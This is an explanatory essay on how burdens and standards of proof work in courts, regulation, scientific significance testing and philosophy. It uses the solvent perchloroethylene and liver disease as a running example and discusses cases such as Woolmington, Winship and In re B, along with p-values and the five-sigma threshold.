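# Burden of Proof in Science, Law and Philosophy: Who Must Justify a Claim, and Why It Matters

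## What a burden of proof is

A burden of proof is the obligation to justify a claim, and the party who carries it loses if the question stays open. Courts have explicit rules about it, and lawyers still quote a Latin maxim that whoever brings the charge must prove it. Scientists do something similar when they assume "no effect" until the evidence counts against it. Philosophers disagree about whether two people arguing without a judge or a deadline have any such obligation to each other. In all three settings, the burden matters most when the evidence is middling, because overwhelming evidence settles a question no matter who had to produce it.

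### One solvent, four forums

Dry cleaners use a liquid called perchloroethylene (PCE) to clean clothes, and factories use it to degrease metal. The evidence suggests but does not establish that PCE causes liver disease in people who work with it.

PCE from a nearby dry cleaner and a related solvent, trichloroethylene (TCE), contaminated the drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. In the National Research Council's *Contaminated Water Supplies at Camp Lejeune* (2009), a committee of scientists graded the research on both solvents, most of it on workers. The committee found "limited/suggestive" evidence of an association between fatty liver and long exposure at high concentrations, meaning that human studies point to a link but cannot rule out chance and bias. It found no such evidence at low concentrations. Rodents given high doses also suffered liver damage,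 but they are more susceptible to these solvents than people are. The committee did not think the evidence was strong enough to infer that the solvents caused any of the diseases it reviewed.

A 2025 study adds to the suspicion. Yinan Su of the University of Southern California and colleagues analysed a national health survey of 1,614 American adults, 116 of whom had detectable PCE in their blood. After adjustment for age, alcohol use and several other factors, those 116 had 3.2 times the odds of significant liver fibrosis, or scarring, according to The Medical Republic's *Common dry cleaning agent linked to liver fibrosis*. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was wide, from 1.2 to 8.2. The survey also measured people only once, so it could not follow anyone from exposure to disease.

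Now suppose that a worker with a damaged liver sues the solvent's manufacturer. The jury must decide whether the solvent more likely than not caused the illness, and if the jurors find the evidence evenly balanced, the worker loses. That rule can decide a case, as it did for one of the two claims for injury and disease benefits in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Administrative judges, who hear such claims without a jury, had for decades followed a "true doubt" rule, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. One claimant was the widow of Michael Santoro, who had hurt his back and neck at work, learned within months that he had nerve cancer, and died soon afterwards. She argued that the injury had disabled and killed him. The judge found the two sides' evidence equally probative and awarded her benefits. The Supreme Court held,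 by six votes to three, that federal law puts the burden on the person seeking the award, so the claimant must lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. When the case went back, a judge found the evidence at best in balance and the widow lost, according to the insurance-industry blog AmEquity.

A journal handles the question about the solvent differently. In *Liver International*, Su and colleagues reported an association, wrote that their design could not establish causation, and called for studies that follow people over time. Their result met the field's usual test for an association, a convention based on significance thresholds, because the confidence interval excludes 1, the value for equal odds. The sceptic's position on causation stands for now, but further studies could change that.

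The people worried about PCE had more success with the regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and in December 2024 it found that PCE does and ordered a phase-out of most commercial uses. EPA's fact sheet, *2024 Final Risk Management Rule for Perchloroethylene under TSCA* (2025), lists liver damage among the health risks, alongside kidney damage and other effects, so the rule is not based on liver damage alone. The rule is also not secure. In July 2026, with court challenges pending and a wider reconsideration of the rule under way, EPA (2026) extended some of the compliance dates but left the finding of unreasonable risk in place.

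A philosopher might decline to name a winner. Someone who asserts that PCE causes liver disease must give reasons, and on one common view, so must someone who asserts that it does not. A third person, who says only that the matter is unclear, has asserted neither. The philosopher would reject the step from "nobody has proved harm" to "it is harmless", a fallacy traditionally called the argument from ignorance. The National Research Council committee's scale guards against the same mistake by using separate grades for evidence of no association and evidence too poor to tell.

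### Four things in one phrase

These forums disagree partly because they are deciding different things. The phrase "burden of proof" conflates four questions: who carries the burden, for which proposition, to what standard, and what stands by default if nobody meets that standard.

| Forum | Who carries the burden | Proposition | Standard | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil jury | The worker | The solvent caused this worker's illness | More likely than not | No compensation |
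| Journal | The researchers | People with PCE in their blood have more liver fibrosis | Statistical convention and reviewers' judgement | No established association |
| Regulator | The agency | PCE presents an unreasonable risk | Whatever the statute requires | The solvent stays in use |
| Philosopher | In dispute | Whatever each party asserts | In dispute | Suspended judgement |

Changing one column can reverse the outcome even when the evidence stays the same. In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that a carcinogen had no safe level of exposure unless somebody clearly proved one. It therefore cut the workplace limit for benzene, another solvent, from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had tied benzene to leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence about exposure at 10 parts per million. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down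 in 1980. Four justices held that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove a safe level. Three of the four added that the agency had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk, though its proof could fall well short of scientific certainty. The lack of evidence about low doses had led to the strict limit under OSHA's policy, but after the ruling it left the old limit in place.

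The proposition to be proved can change without anyone noticing. HealthDay's *Tetrachloroethylene Tied to Risk for Significant Liver Fibrosis* (2025) quotes a statement by Brian Lee, who co-wrote the 2025 study, about two people alike in health and background, only one of whom gets a diseased liver. Lee said exposure to PCE "may be the reason" for the difference. That is close to what a plaintiff would have to prove about one particular liver. The survey measured a difference between groups, which supports a weaker claim, and Lee relies on the word "may" to go from that to a claim about an individual.

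Legislatures can also deliberately change the proposition to be proved. In 2012 Congress required the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to treat former residents of Camp Lejeune for any of 15 conditions. Fatty liver is on the list, and the Institute of Medicine's *Review of VA Clinical Guidance for the Health Conditions* (2015) traces its inclusion to the "limited/suggestive" grade of 2009. According to VA's *Guidance for Veterans Health Administration (VHA) Staff*, the department owes this care even where the medical evidence is insufficient to attribute the illness to the base. A plaintiff with only that grade of evidence would probably lose before a civil jury, but the veteran gets treatment because Congress removed the requirement to prove causation.

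### Production, persuasion and the two kinds of error

Lawyers divide the burden in two. The *burden of production* is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be considered. In the solvent case, a toxicologist's testimony that PCE can injure the liver might meet this burden; without such evidence, the judge would end the case before the jury deliberated. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to have convinced the decision-maker by the end, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Greenwich Collieries*, the court had to decide which of the two Congress meant by "burden of proof" in a 1946 statute. The evidence scholar James Bradley Thayer had complained about the term's ambiguity in 1898. The burden of production can shift between the parties during a trial, while the burden of persuasion on a given point generally stays with the party that started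 with it.

A *presumption* is a proposition that the decision-maker treats as true until enough evidence is shown against it. The other worker in *Greenwich Collieries*, Andrew Ondecko, had been a coal miner for 31 years, and a regulation presumed that any miner with black lung disease and at least ten years in the mines had got it from the work. A similar rule for solvents might presume that anyone with fatty liver and ten years at a degreasing tank had got it from the work. The employer would then have to produce evidence against this, such as evidence of heavy drinking. How much a presumption helps depends on which burden it shifts. AmEquity notes that the presumptions in the statute behind the Santoro claim shift only the burden of production, so a claimant who benefits from one can still lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

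The closest concept in science is the *null hypothesis*, the hypothesis that researchers keep in a statistical test unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. In Su and colleagues' study, it was that adults with PCE in their blood are no more likely to have liver fibrosis than adults without it. Researchers can keep a null hypothesis without believing it. They may keep it only because their study had too few participants to detect a difference.

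Any rule for accepting claims will sometimes lead to one of two kinds of error. A *false positive* is accepting a claim that is false. For example, a manufacturer might compensate a worker for liver damage that alcohol caused, or dry cleaners might give up a solvent that doesn't harm the liver. A *false negative* is failing to accept a claim that is true, so that a sick worker goes without compensation and others continue to be exposed. By this definition, a committee that suspends judgement about a real hazard also produces a false negative, even if its caution is reasonable. For a fixed body of evidence, a stricter standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and reducing both requires better evidence.

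### How far evidence should move a belief

None of these terms settles how much a given piece of evidence is worth. The standard tool for that is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the new evidence is counted. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take a juror who starts out thinking it 20% likely that the solvent caused the worker's illness, which is odds of 1 to 4, and who then hears evidence four times as probable if it did as if it did not:

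1/4 × 4 = 1

The juror ends at even odds, a probability of 50%, and the worker loses on the tie. A likelihood ratio of 5 would have produced odds of 5 to 4, about 56%, and the worker would have won. Someone who started from the same prior but wanted to be 95% sure would need odds of 19 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 76. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people can agree on what a study is worth and still disagree about whether it proves anything, because they may have different priors or apply different standards.

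The figure of 3.2 from the blood survey compares the odds of fibrosis in two groups of people. It is easy to mistake for a likelihood ratio, which would compare how well two hypotheses predict the survey's result. One of those hypotheses would have to include the possibility that something else about people with PCE in their blood explains the difference.

Bayes' rule does not assign a burden of proof either. It yields a probability, but it does not determine who must find the evidence, how high the probability must be, or what happens if it is lower.

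### Decisions that cannot wait and questions that can

A court has to decide by a certain date. The jury in the solvent case cannot wait for a longer study, so the law needs a rule, the burden of persuasion, for reaching a result when the jury can't tell which side is right. The result is also final once the appeals have run out. The worker ordinarily cannot return to court, even if a better study appears ten years later.

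A scientific community has no such date. Members of the Camp Lejeune committee disagreed about how likely it was that the water had harmed anyone, but they published a joint report because they agreed that the evidence did not settle the matter. In 2009, the human evidence linked only high exposures to liver problems. The 2025 survey found an association with a different liver condition at exposure levels present in the general population. That reopened the question of low exposures without an appeal or a new trial.

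The difference is one of degree. Regulators fall between the two, since an agency that waits has in effect decided to leave the solvent in use, but it can revise its rules later, as EPA is now doing with PCE. People who suspend judgement about a cause must also still decide what to do. The committee advised the Navy not to wait for more studies before acting on Camp Lejeune because it thought further research unlikely ever to give a definitive answer, as the National Academies' *Scientific Evidence Of Health Problems From Past Contamination Of Drinking Water* (2009) explained to the public.

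Whether it matters which side bears the burden of proof is partly an empirical question, and the evidence on it is uneven. Legal rules show how courts assign burdens and what reasons judges give, but a well-reasoned rule can still work badly. Philosophers can test whether those reasons apply to disputes that have no judge. A mathematical model can identify which standard of proof does least harm, if we accept its assumptions about how much harm each error does. Experiments can isolate the effect of a burden on people's judgements, though usually in made-up cases with nothing at stake. The history of science offers disputes with real stakes, but nobody can rerun them with the burden on the other side. The closest substitute is to compare what happened before and after a legislature or court moved the burden on a question still in dispute.

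## The rules courts follow and the reasons for them

Courts have been deciding disputes on incomplete evidence for thousands of years. The Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian collection of laws, prescribed death for some litigants who failed to bring their evidence to trial, according to *Requiem for the Burden of Proof* (Nieva-Fenoll, 2022). That long experience makes legal rules a useful guide to who should carry the burden of proof. But a rule can also last for centuries because lawyers copy it from one another, as happened with the English rule on who must prove that a killing was murder.

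### From the Roman maxims to Thayer's two duties

Lawyers still quote maxims on the burden of proof from the Digest, a compilation of Roman legal writing that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. The jurist Paulus wrote that the burden of proof falls on the person who asserts something, not on the person who denies it. About a century earlier, Celsus had written that a defendant who raises an exception must prove it. An exception was a defence that defeated the claim without denying it. If a lender sued for a debt and the borrower replied that the lender had agreed not to collect, the lender had to prove the loan and the borrower had to prove the agreement.

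James Bradley Thayer, who taught law at Harvard, thought that these maxims had been clear under Roman procedure and had become confused in English common law. He discussed them in an 1890 article, "The Burden of Proof". In classical Rome, a magistrate put the claim and any exception into writing before a judge heard the evidence, so it was easy to see who had asserted what. A common-law defendant could often answer the whole claim with a general denial and raise any excuses at the trial. According to William Hawkins's *Pleas of the Crown*, an old English treatise, someone who had killed by accident could not plead the accident separately, but had to plead "not guilty" and then give evidence of it. He could be seen as asserting an accident, in which case the maxim puts the burden on him, or as denying a murder, in which case it puts the burden on the prosecution.

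Common-law jury trials added to the confusion. The judge must decide whether there is enough evidence for the jurors to consider, and lawyers also called the duty to supply that evidence "the burden of proof". Thayer separated this duty from the duty to establish the case, and lawyers now call the two the burdens of production and persuasion.

Nieva-Fenoll, a Spanish scholar of procedure, doubts that Rome had a rule about the burden of proof. He reads the passages in the Digest as advice to judges about which party was likely to have the evidence. On his account, medieval jurists took the advice too literally and turned it into a rule, which suited the procedure of their own courts. A plaintiff who offered no evidence at the outset normally lost at once. If both sides offered evidence, the judge usually added it up instead of listening to the witnesses. Two witnesses or one public document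 made a full proof, and a single witness or a private document counted for about half. A litigant with ten witnesses, a public document and a private one had 6.5 proofs and would lose to an opponent with twelve witnesses and two private documents, who had 7.

### How much proof is enough

Modern courts do not count witnesses, so they need another standard for how much evidence is enough. In criminal trials that standard is tied to the presumption of innocence, under which the prosecution must prove guilt and the accused need not prove anything. The leading English authority is *Woolmington v. DPP* (1935), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Reginald Woolmington, a 21-year-old farm worker, took a sawn-off gun to the house where his wife was living after she had left him, and the gun went off and killed her. He said he had meant to frighten her by threatening suicide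 and that the shot was an accident. The trial judge told the jurors that once the Crown had proved she died at his hands, Woolmington had to satisfy them that the killing was an accident or something else less than murder. They convicted him, and he faced a death sentence.

The House of Lords quashed the conviction. Viscount Sankey traced the trial judge's instruction to a 1762 textbook by Sir Michael Foster, found no earlier authority for it, and noted that nearly every later textbook had repeated it. Defendants could not testify before 1898, so under Foster's rule many had to prove an accident without their own testimony. Sankey held that the prosecution must prove both the killing and the malicious intent, and that a reasonable doubt about either entitles the accused to an acquittal. He called this duty a "golden thread" always visible in English criminal law, with exceptions for insanity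 and any others created by Parliament.

That is historically doubtful. According to *The Need to Abolish Defenses to Crime* (Quigley, 1990), English courts had long made accused people prove their defences, by analogy with civil cases, and broke with the practice only in 1935. *'Well, the burden never shifts, but it does'* (Crosby, 2022) also treats the 1935 ruling as a judicial innovation. So the best-known rule about the burden of proof in English law is less than a century old in its present form, and it replaced a rule that had lasted longer.

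The U.S. Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, for children as well as adults. A New York family court judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, and the judge conceded that the proof might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. He sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, with possible yearly extensions until the boy turned 18. New York's highest court upheld the order and called the difference between the two standards "tenuous", but the Supreme Court cited the judge's concession as evidence that the difference was real. Three justices dissented, among them Hugo Black, who objected that the Constitution does not mention such a standard.

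Nine years later the U.S. Supreme Court described three levels of proof in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous, and argued that the state should have to meet the criminal standard. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the lowest standard, the ordinary civil one, is for disputes about money, where the two sides share the risk of error about equally. The highest is proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which criminal cases require because society takes almost the whole risk on itself. Between them is "clear and convincing" evidence, which courts already required in matters such as deportation and, in some states, fraud. The Court held that a state needs at least this much to commit someone against their will. Burger also admitted that no directly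 relevant studies had tested whether jurors understand the differences, and guessed that they understand the middle standard least well.

English judges recognise only two standards of proof, the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt, as Lord Carswell said in *In re Doherty*, according to the legal blog post *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008). On the same day in June 2008, the House of Lords decided *In re B (Children)*, in which a local authority had sought to protect four children. One of the girls said that her stepfather had sexually abused her. After a 30-day hearing, the judge could not find that either she or her stepfather was probably telling the truth, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Important House of Lords Case on Standard of Proof in Care Proceedings* (2008). The judge also could not rule out a real possibility of abuse, but the House of Lords held that this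 was not enough. Lord Hoffmann compared a disputed fact to a binary digit whose "only values are 0 and 1". If the party with the burden fails to prove that something happened, the court must treat it as not having happened.

*In re B* also ended a long argument about whether the civil standard rises with the gravity of the accusation, as some judges had suggested. Hoffmann said that there is only one civil standard, more likely than not, and that what varies is how probable an event was to begin with. He had earlier remarked that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in a London park was a lioness than to show that it was an Alsatian. Suppose the odds against a lioness are 10,000 to 1 before anyone reports seeing one. A report makes a lioness more likely than a dog only if it is more than 10,000 times as probable when the animal is a lioness as when it is a dog. The standard is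 the same for both animals, and the lioness needs stronger evidence only because it was so much less probable at the start. A grave accusation may be improbable in this way, but Baroness Hale saw no necessary connection between how serious an allegation is and how likely it is to be true.

### A burden that moves and one that stays

Thayer's distinction is clearest when a court shifts one burden to the opposing party but not the other. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the steps for doing this in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). Burdine had applied to become project director in her division of a Texas state agency. The agency left the post open for six months, then gave it to a man from another division. It dismissed Burdine and two colleagues, keeping a man as the division's only professional employee besides the new director. The agency soon rehired her in another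 position, but she sued for sex discrimination.

An employee in such a case begins by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that she was qualified, that she applied for an available job, and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. This is not hard to prove, but it eliminates the most common innocent explanations for the rejection. The court then presumes discrimination, and an employer that offers no answer loses.

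To avoid that, the employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason. The agency's executive director testified that the three people he dismissed had not worked well together. Such evidence must be clear, specific and admissible, so a lawyer's assertion in argument is not enough. The employer only has to raise a genuine question about whether it discriminated, and does not have to convince the judge that the reason it gave was the real one. Once the employer has raised that question, the presumption no longer applies, although the judge may still consider the facts that supported it.

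The employee must now persuade the judge that the employer intentionally discriminated. She can argue that a discriminatory motive was more likely, or that the employer's explanation is not believable. If the judge cannot decide, she loses, just as she would have if the burden of production had never moved. In 1993 the Supreme Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* that a judge who disbelieves the employer's explanation may still find that the employee has not proved discrimination.

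The appeals court in *Burdine* had required the employer to prove both its reason and that the people it hired or kept were better qualified. It feared that employers would otherwise make up respectable explanations. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. It said that a specific explanation gives the employee something to attack, that employers will try to prove their explanations anyway because they want to win, and that the employee can obtain the employer's evidence before trial, as well as the government's investigation files. These are all predictions about how litigation works in practice, and the second offers little reassurance to an employee whose employer is good at inventing reasons.

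### Why the burden falls where it does

The most common reason for putting the burden on one side is that that side is asking the court to change something. Wexler and Effron (1984) point out in *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action* that the person who starts a lawsuit generally has to state a legally sound claim and then prove it. They also show how much the burden depends on what the law treats as the existing state of affairs. British Columbia's Agricultural Land Commission Act, for example, reserved certain land for farming. An owner who applied for permission to try something new would probably have had to show that it was a farm use. If the owner didn't apply and the commission went to court to stop the project, the commission would probably have had to show that it was not a farm use. The definition of farm use and the precedents would be the same in both cases.

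Courts also consider who has the evidence. An employer knows why it dismissed someone, which is a good reason to make it explain the dismissal. But access to the evidence does not always decide who bears the burden. Woolmington knew better than anyone else alive how the gun went off, and the House of Lords still put the burden on the prosecution.

The difference between the two possible mistakes outweighed it there. Justice John Marshall Harlan explained this reason most fully in *Winship*. He wrote that a judge or jury can only form a belief about what probably happened, and that some of those beliefs will be wrong. With a lower standard of proof, fewer guilty people go free but more innocent people are convicted. Harlan thought that in a suit over money, a mistake in favour of one side is generally no worse than a mistake in favour of the other, so the right standard is "more likely than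 not". In a criminal trial, he thought, convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. Courts that follow this reasoning will accept more mistakes to avoid the worst kind, which is one reason for the view that law does not chiefly aim at truth. Decision theorists have since turned the comparison into a numerical threshold, which Harlan did not try to do.

In *Addington* the Court made the same comparison and found it less one-sided. A wrongful commitment takes away a person's liberty, but doctors and relatives have continuing opportunities to correct it, and a severely ill person who goes untreated is not fully free either. These considerations supported a standard between the ordinary civil standard and the criminal one.

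Sometimes a rule requires proof that is impossible to supply, which lawyers call *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. For example, the owner of a patent on a manufacturing process may see a rival selling the same product but have no way to find out how the rival makes it. If the owner must prove that the rival used the patented process, the patent may be worthless. A court can shift the burden by presuming that the rival used the process unless the rival shows otherwise, or it can make the burden possible to meet by giving the owner access to the rival's records. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires member states to shift the burden in certain cases.

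Similar worries affect the standard of proof. Burger doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain. He thought that requiring such proof would leave many people without the care they needed. In *In re B*, Hale objected to a standard that was too low. If a real possibility of abuse were enough for a court to intervene, she wrote, the alleged abuser would have to prove that it had not happened. People who blame a chemical for their illness have a similar difficulty proving that the chemical caused it.

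These reasons can conflict, and judges have no agreed way of ranking them. Quigley thought that courts and legislatures had mostly not reached principled positions on who should prove a defence to a crime. The American rule on insanity supports his view. In 1895 the Supreme Court made federal prosecutors prove that the accused was sane. In 1982 a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity, and two years later Congress required the accused to prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence. Congress had come to prefer the risk of convicting an insane person to the risk of acquitting a sane one, although neither sanity nor insanity had become easier to prove.

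### Proof or policy

Wexler and Effron would say that this is what a burden of proof always is. They object that the word "proof" makes a choice between two sides look like logic. They imagine a driver who reaches a traffic light showing red and green at once. Nothing has proved that the red light is correct, but the driver has to stop because of a decision about which mistake to avoid.

Their main example is the English law of nuisance, which lets people sue neighbours who use their land harmfully. In 1611 a man won his case against a neighbour who had built a pigsty beside his house, because the judges thought the house had become unfit to live in. They added that he would have lost if it had only become less delightful. Over the next century or so the courts made it easier for plaintiffs to win, then made it harder again during the Industrial Revolution. In 1752 a judge ruled that darkening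 a neighbour's windows was not reason enough to stop a wall from going up, since otherwise nobody could build on empty ground in the city. In 1865 Lord Wensleydale said that business could not go on if plaintiffs insisted on their extreme rights. In Wexler and Effron's reading, the judges were deciding how much harm people should have to put up with for the sake of economic development, and expressing that decision as a burden of proof.

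Somebody does choose, as the critics say, but the choice is less hidden than they claim. Harlan and Burger both said openly that they were comparing the harm different mistakes do to society. The nuisance cases are also an awkward example because, as Wexler and Effron themselves say, the burden of bringing the case always stayed with the injured person. The judges changed the harm that person had to prove. Wexler and Effron want to merge the question of who must prove something with the question of what they must prove, but both questions are needed to describe what the judges did.

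Their claim that lawmakers can easily swap elements of a crime for defences is better supported. Quigley reports that the U.S. Supreme Court has held that a state may not make the accused disprove an element of a crime, but may make the accused prove a defence outside the crime's definition. So if something is difficult to prove, a legislature can sometimes leave it out of the definition and let the accused raise the issue as a defence. In 1987 the Court allowed Ohio to make a woman accused of murder prove that she had acted in self-defence, a rule the state dropped in 2019.

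### Whether a judge needs a burden at all

Nieva-Fenoll would abolish the burden of proof. He argues that it mattered who supplied each proof when judges counted them, but the reforms of the 19th century allowed judges to weigh all the evidence freely, whoever had brought it. A document from the defendant could then win the case for the plaintiff. In his view, a judge who has weighed all the evidence does not need a burden of proof to decide the case. He thinks that courts that say they are shifting the burden to the side with better access to the evidence are actually inferring that a party that could easily produce a record and does not is probably hiding something. Nieva-Fenoll concedes that the burden of production has a function in English and American courts, where a judge can end a hopeless case before trial, but he regards that procedure as a relic of the Middle Ages. He also distrusts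 standards of proof, because he thinks that nobody can measure the probability of a past event well enough to apply a threshold to it.

Practice on the European continent partly supports him. According to Quigley, the terms "burden of production" and "burden of persuasion" never entered the legal vocabulary there. German trial judges must search out the truth themselves, and some scholars conclude that it is wrong to say that the prosecutor carries a burden of persuasion. When Quigley was writing, French jurors got no instruction about burdens. The law required them to answer a single question: "Are you thoroughly convinced?"

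But a juror who is not thoroughly convinced must answer no, which favours the accused. The French question therefore assigns the risk of doubt to the prosecution without using the word "burden". Free weighing, like Bayes' rule, does not determine who wins when the judge is still undecided after weighing everything. The judge in *In re B* was in that position after 30 days of evidence. An inference from silence would not have helped him, because he could not decide whether to believe the girl or her stepfather.

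Hale wrote in the same case that a judge can generally make up his mind without relying on the burden of proof, which is close to Nieva-Fenoll's account of ordinary practice. Leading cases don't show how often the burden decides the outcome, because appeals courts tend to hear the cases in which something about it went wrong. *In re B* and *Greenwich Collieries* establish at most that the burden sometimes decides the outcome and that a court needs some rule for those cases.

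Nieva-Fenoll hopes that science will make ties rarer. DNA, phone records and security cameras can already settle facts that once depended on a witness's memory. He would like judges to manage expert findings instead of relying on their own intuition. That might well reduce ties over who was in a room or who signed a contract. It would help less in the case of the worker with the damaged liver, because a judge who adopted the Camp Lejeune committee's conclusion would still have to rule for the worker or the manufacturer.

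## How statistical testing places the burden in science

A significance test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims an effect. Researchers reject the null hypothesis only when the data would be surprising if it were true, so ambiguous data are not enough to reject it.

Researchers measure how surprising their data are with a *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose a woman says that she can predict coin tosses, and she gets 60 right out of 100. Someone who was only guessing would do at least that well about 2.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.028. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is "statistically significant", so researchers would reject the hypothesis that she was guessing. If she had got 58 right, the p-value would have been 0.067 and they would not have rejected it, even though most guessers would get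 fewer than 58.

A statistics textbook by Larry Wasserman likens hypothesis testing to a criminal trial, in which the jury acquits unless the evidence of guilt is strong. Dale (2023), in *Confirming the Null*, finds two faults with that comparison. A jury has to choose, but a researcher can reject the null hypothesis, affirm it or stay undecided. And calling a hypothesis "null" is not a reason to believe it. Courts presume innocence because they think convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but researchers routinely presume "no difference" between two groups when they already have grounds for thinking the groups differ.

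### Two theories of testing

The significance test combines two theories that disagree about what a test is for, though students usually learn it as one method. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who popularised significance tests in the 1920s, treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence against a single hypothesis. A small p-value counted against the hypothesis, while a large one left the question open. Fisher presented the 5% level as a convenience, according to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026).

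Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for making decisions, and the tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing* links their approach to quality control. They added an alternative hypothesis, which specifies in advance how large an effect the test should be able to detect. The tester then limits the long-run rates of false positives when there is no effect and of false negatives when there is an effect of the specified size. The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of that size.

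The alternative hypothesis might be that the woman with the coins gets 60% of tosses right. If the researchers require at least 59 correct out of 100, a guesser will pass about 4% of the time. Someone with the 60% ability will fail about 38% of the time, so a true claim fails much more often than the 5% convention suggests. Reducing that failure rate to 20% would take a little over 150 tosses.

Around 1940, other researchers merged the two theories into the test that most scientists now use, according to *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value*. Perezgonzalez (2015), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, calls the mixture "incongruent". Many researchers kept the 5% threshold but forgot about power. Without knowing a study's power, they cannot tell whether a non-significant result counts against an effect or only means that the study had too few participants.

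Researchers who do plan for power usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a 20% risk of a false negative alongside a 5% risk of a false positive. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed the 80% figure, reasoned that a false positive is about four times as serious as a false negative. Justice Harlan similarly judged that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but he explained his judgement in the case he was deciding, whereas most researchers take Cohen's ratio from a textbook.

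### Why 95% significant is not 95% proved

Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, with 80% power and a 5% threshold.

| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Hypothesis false | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 significant results, 45 (36%) are false. The researchers chose error rates that treat a false positive as four times as serious as a false negative, but they still produce more than twice as many false positives as false negatives because they tested many more false hypotheses than true ones.

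Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A significant result is 16 times as probable if the hypothesis is true (80%) as if it is false (5%). Prior odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. A significant result would make a hypothesis 95% probable only if the hypothesis was about 54% probable before anyone collected the data.

So the 5% threshold doesn't belong on the scale that runs from "more likely than not" to "beyond reasonable doubt", because those standards concern how probable a claim is after all the evidence, while the threshold concerns how often researchers would get such data if the claim were false. In the example, a significant result would make the claim 64% probable, which is enough to win a civil case but not to convict anyone. If only one hypothesis in 20 had been true, the probability would be 46%, too low to win even the civil case. Conversely, a claim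 that was 90% probable beforehand is still about 65% probable after a test with 80% power has failed to reach significance.

Some professional science writers misinterpret the 5% threshold. In 2015 the historian Naomi Oreskes wrote in *The New York Times* that scientists reject a causal claim if there is more than a 5% possibility that chance explains the event. She compared this to refusing a bet in Las Vegas with a nearly 95% chance of winning. The statistician Michael Lavine replied in Sense About Science USA's *Climate Change, Statistical Significance, and Science* (2015) with an imaginary search for breast cancer genes. If researchers test 10,000 genes and only three affect the disease, about 500 of the others will pass the 5% test by chance. If the three real ones pass too, the probability that a significant gene affects the disease is 3 in 503, or 0.6%. Lavine still counted this as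 progress, because the researchers would have about 500 genes to investigate instead of 10,000. The misinterpretation does not settle Oreskes's larger argument about how much proof climate scientists should demand.

Even a careful explanation of p-values can mislead. *Higgs in a box* (2022) warns that the p-value for the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012, is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A few lines later, it gives the physicists' threshold as a 1 in 3.5 million chance that a signal "is only caused by statistical fluctuations", which most readers will take to be that probability.

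### How strict the threshold should be

That threshold is *five sigma*, meaning a result five standard deviations from what the null hypothesis predicts. Grosso and colleagues trace it to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. At the time, physicists looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, and many of the bumps they announced as particles later disappeared. Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps a year but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years.

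Physicists also had reason to distrust their ability to judge histograms by eye. A program called GAME mixed an experimenter's real histogram with a hundred others simulated from a smooth curve with no particle signal. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

Physicists require only 95% confidence to rule out a particle. A false discovery can lead a whole field to search for a particle that doesn't exist, whereas more data will probably correct a false exclusion. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) quotes the physicist Glen Cowan, who said that someone 95% sure that their car keys are not in the kitchen should start looking somewhere else.

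Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, calls a single threshold for all discoveries far too blunt. He suggests three sigma for top quarks produced singly, which the established theory predicts, and seven for supersymmetric particles, which that theory does not include and which could appear in many places. He also shows that the same number of sigmas can support opposite conclusions. If physicists expect 1 event without a new particle and 10 with it, then seeing 10 is a five-sigma result and exactly what the particle would produce. If they run the experiment ten times as long, they expect 10 events without the particle and 100 with it. Seeing 31 would again be about a five-sigma result, but 31 events are more than 100 million times as probable without the particle as with it.

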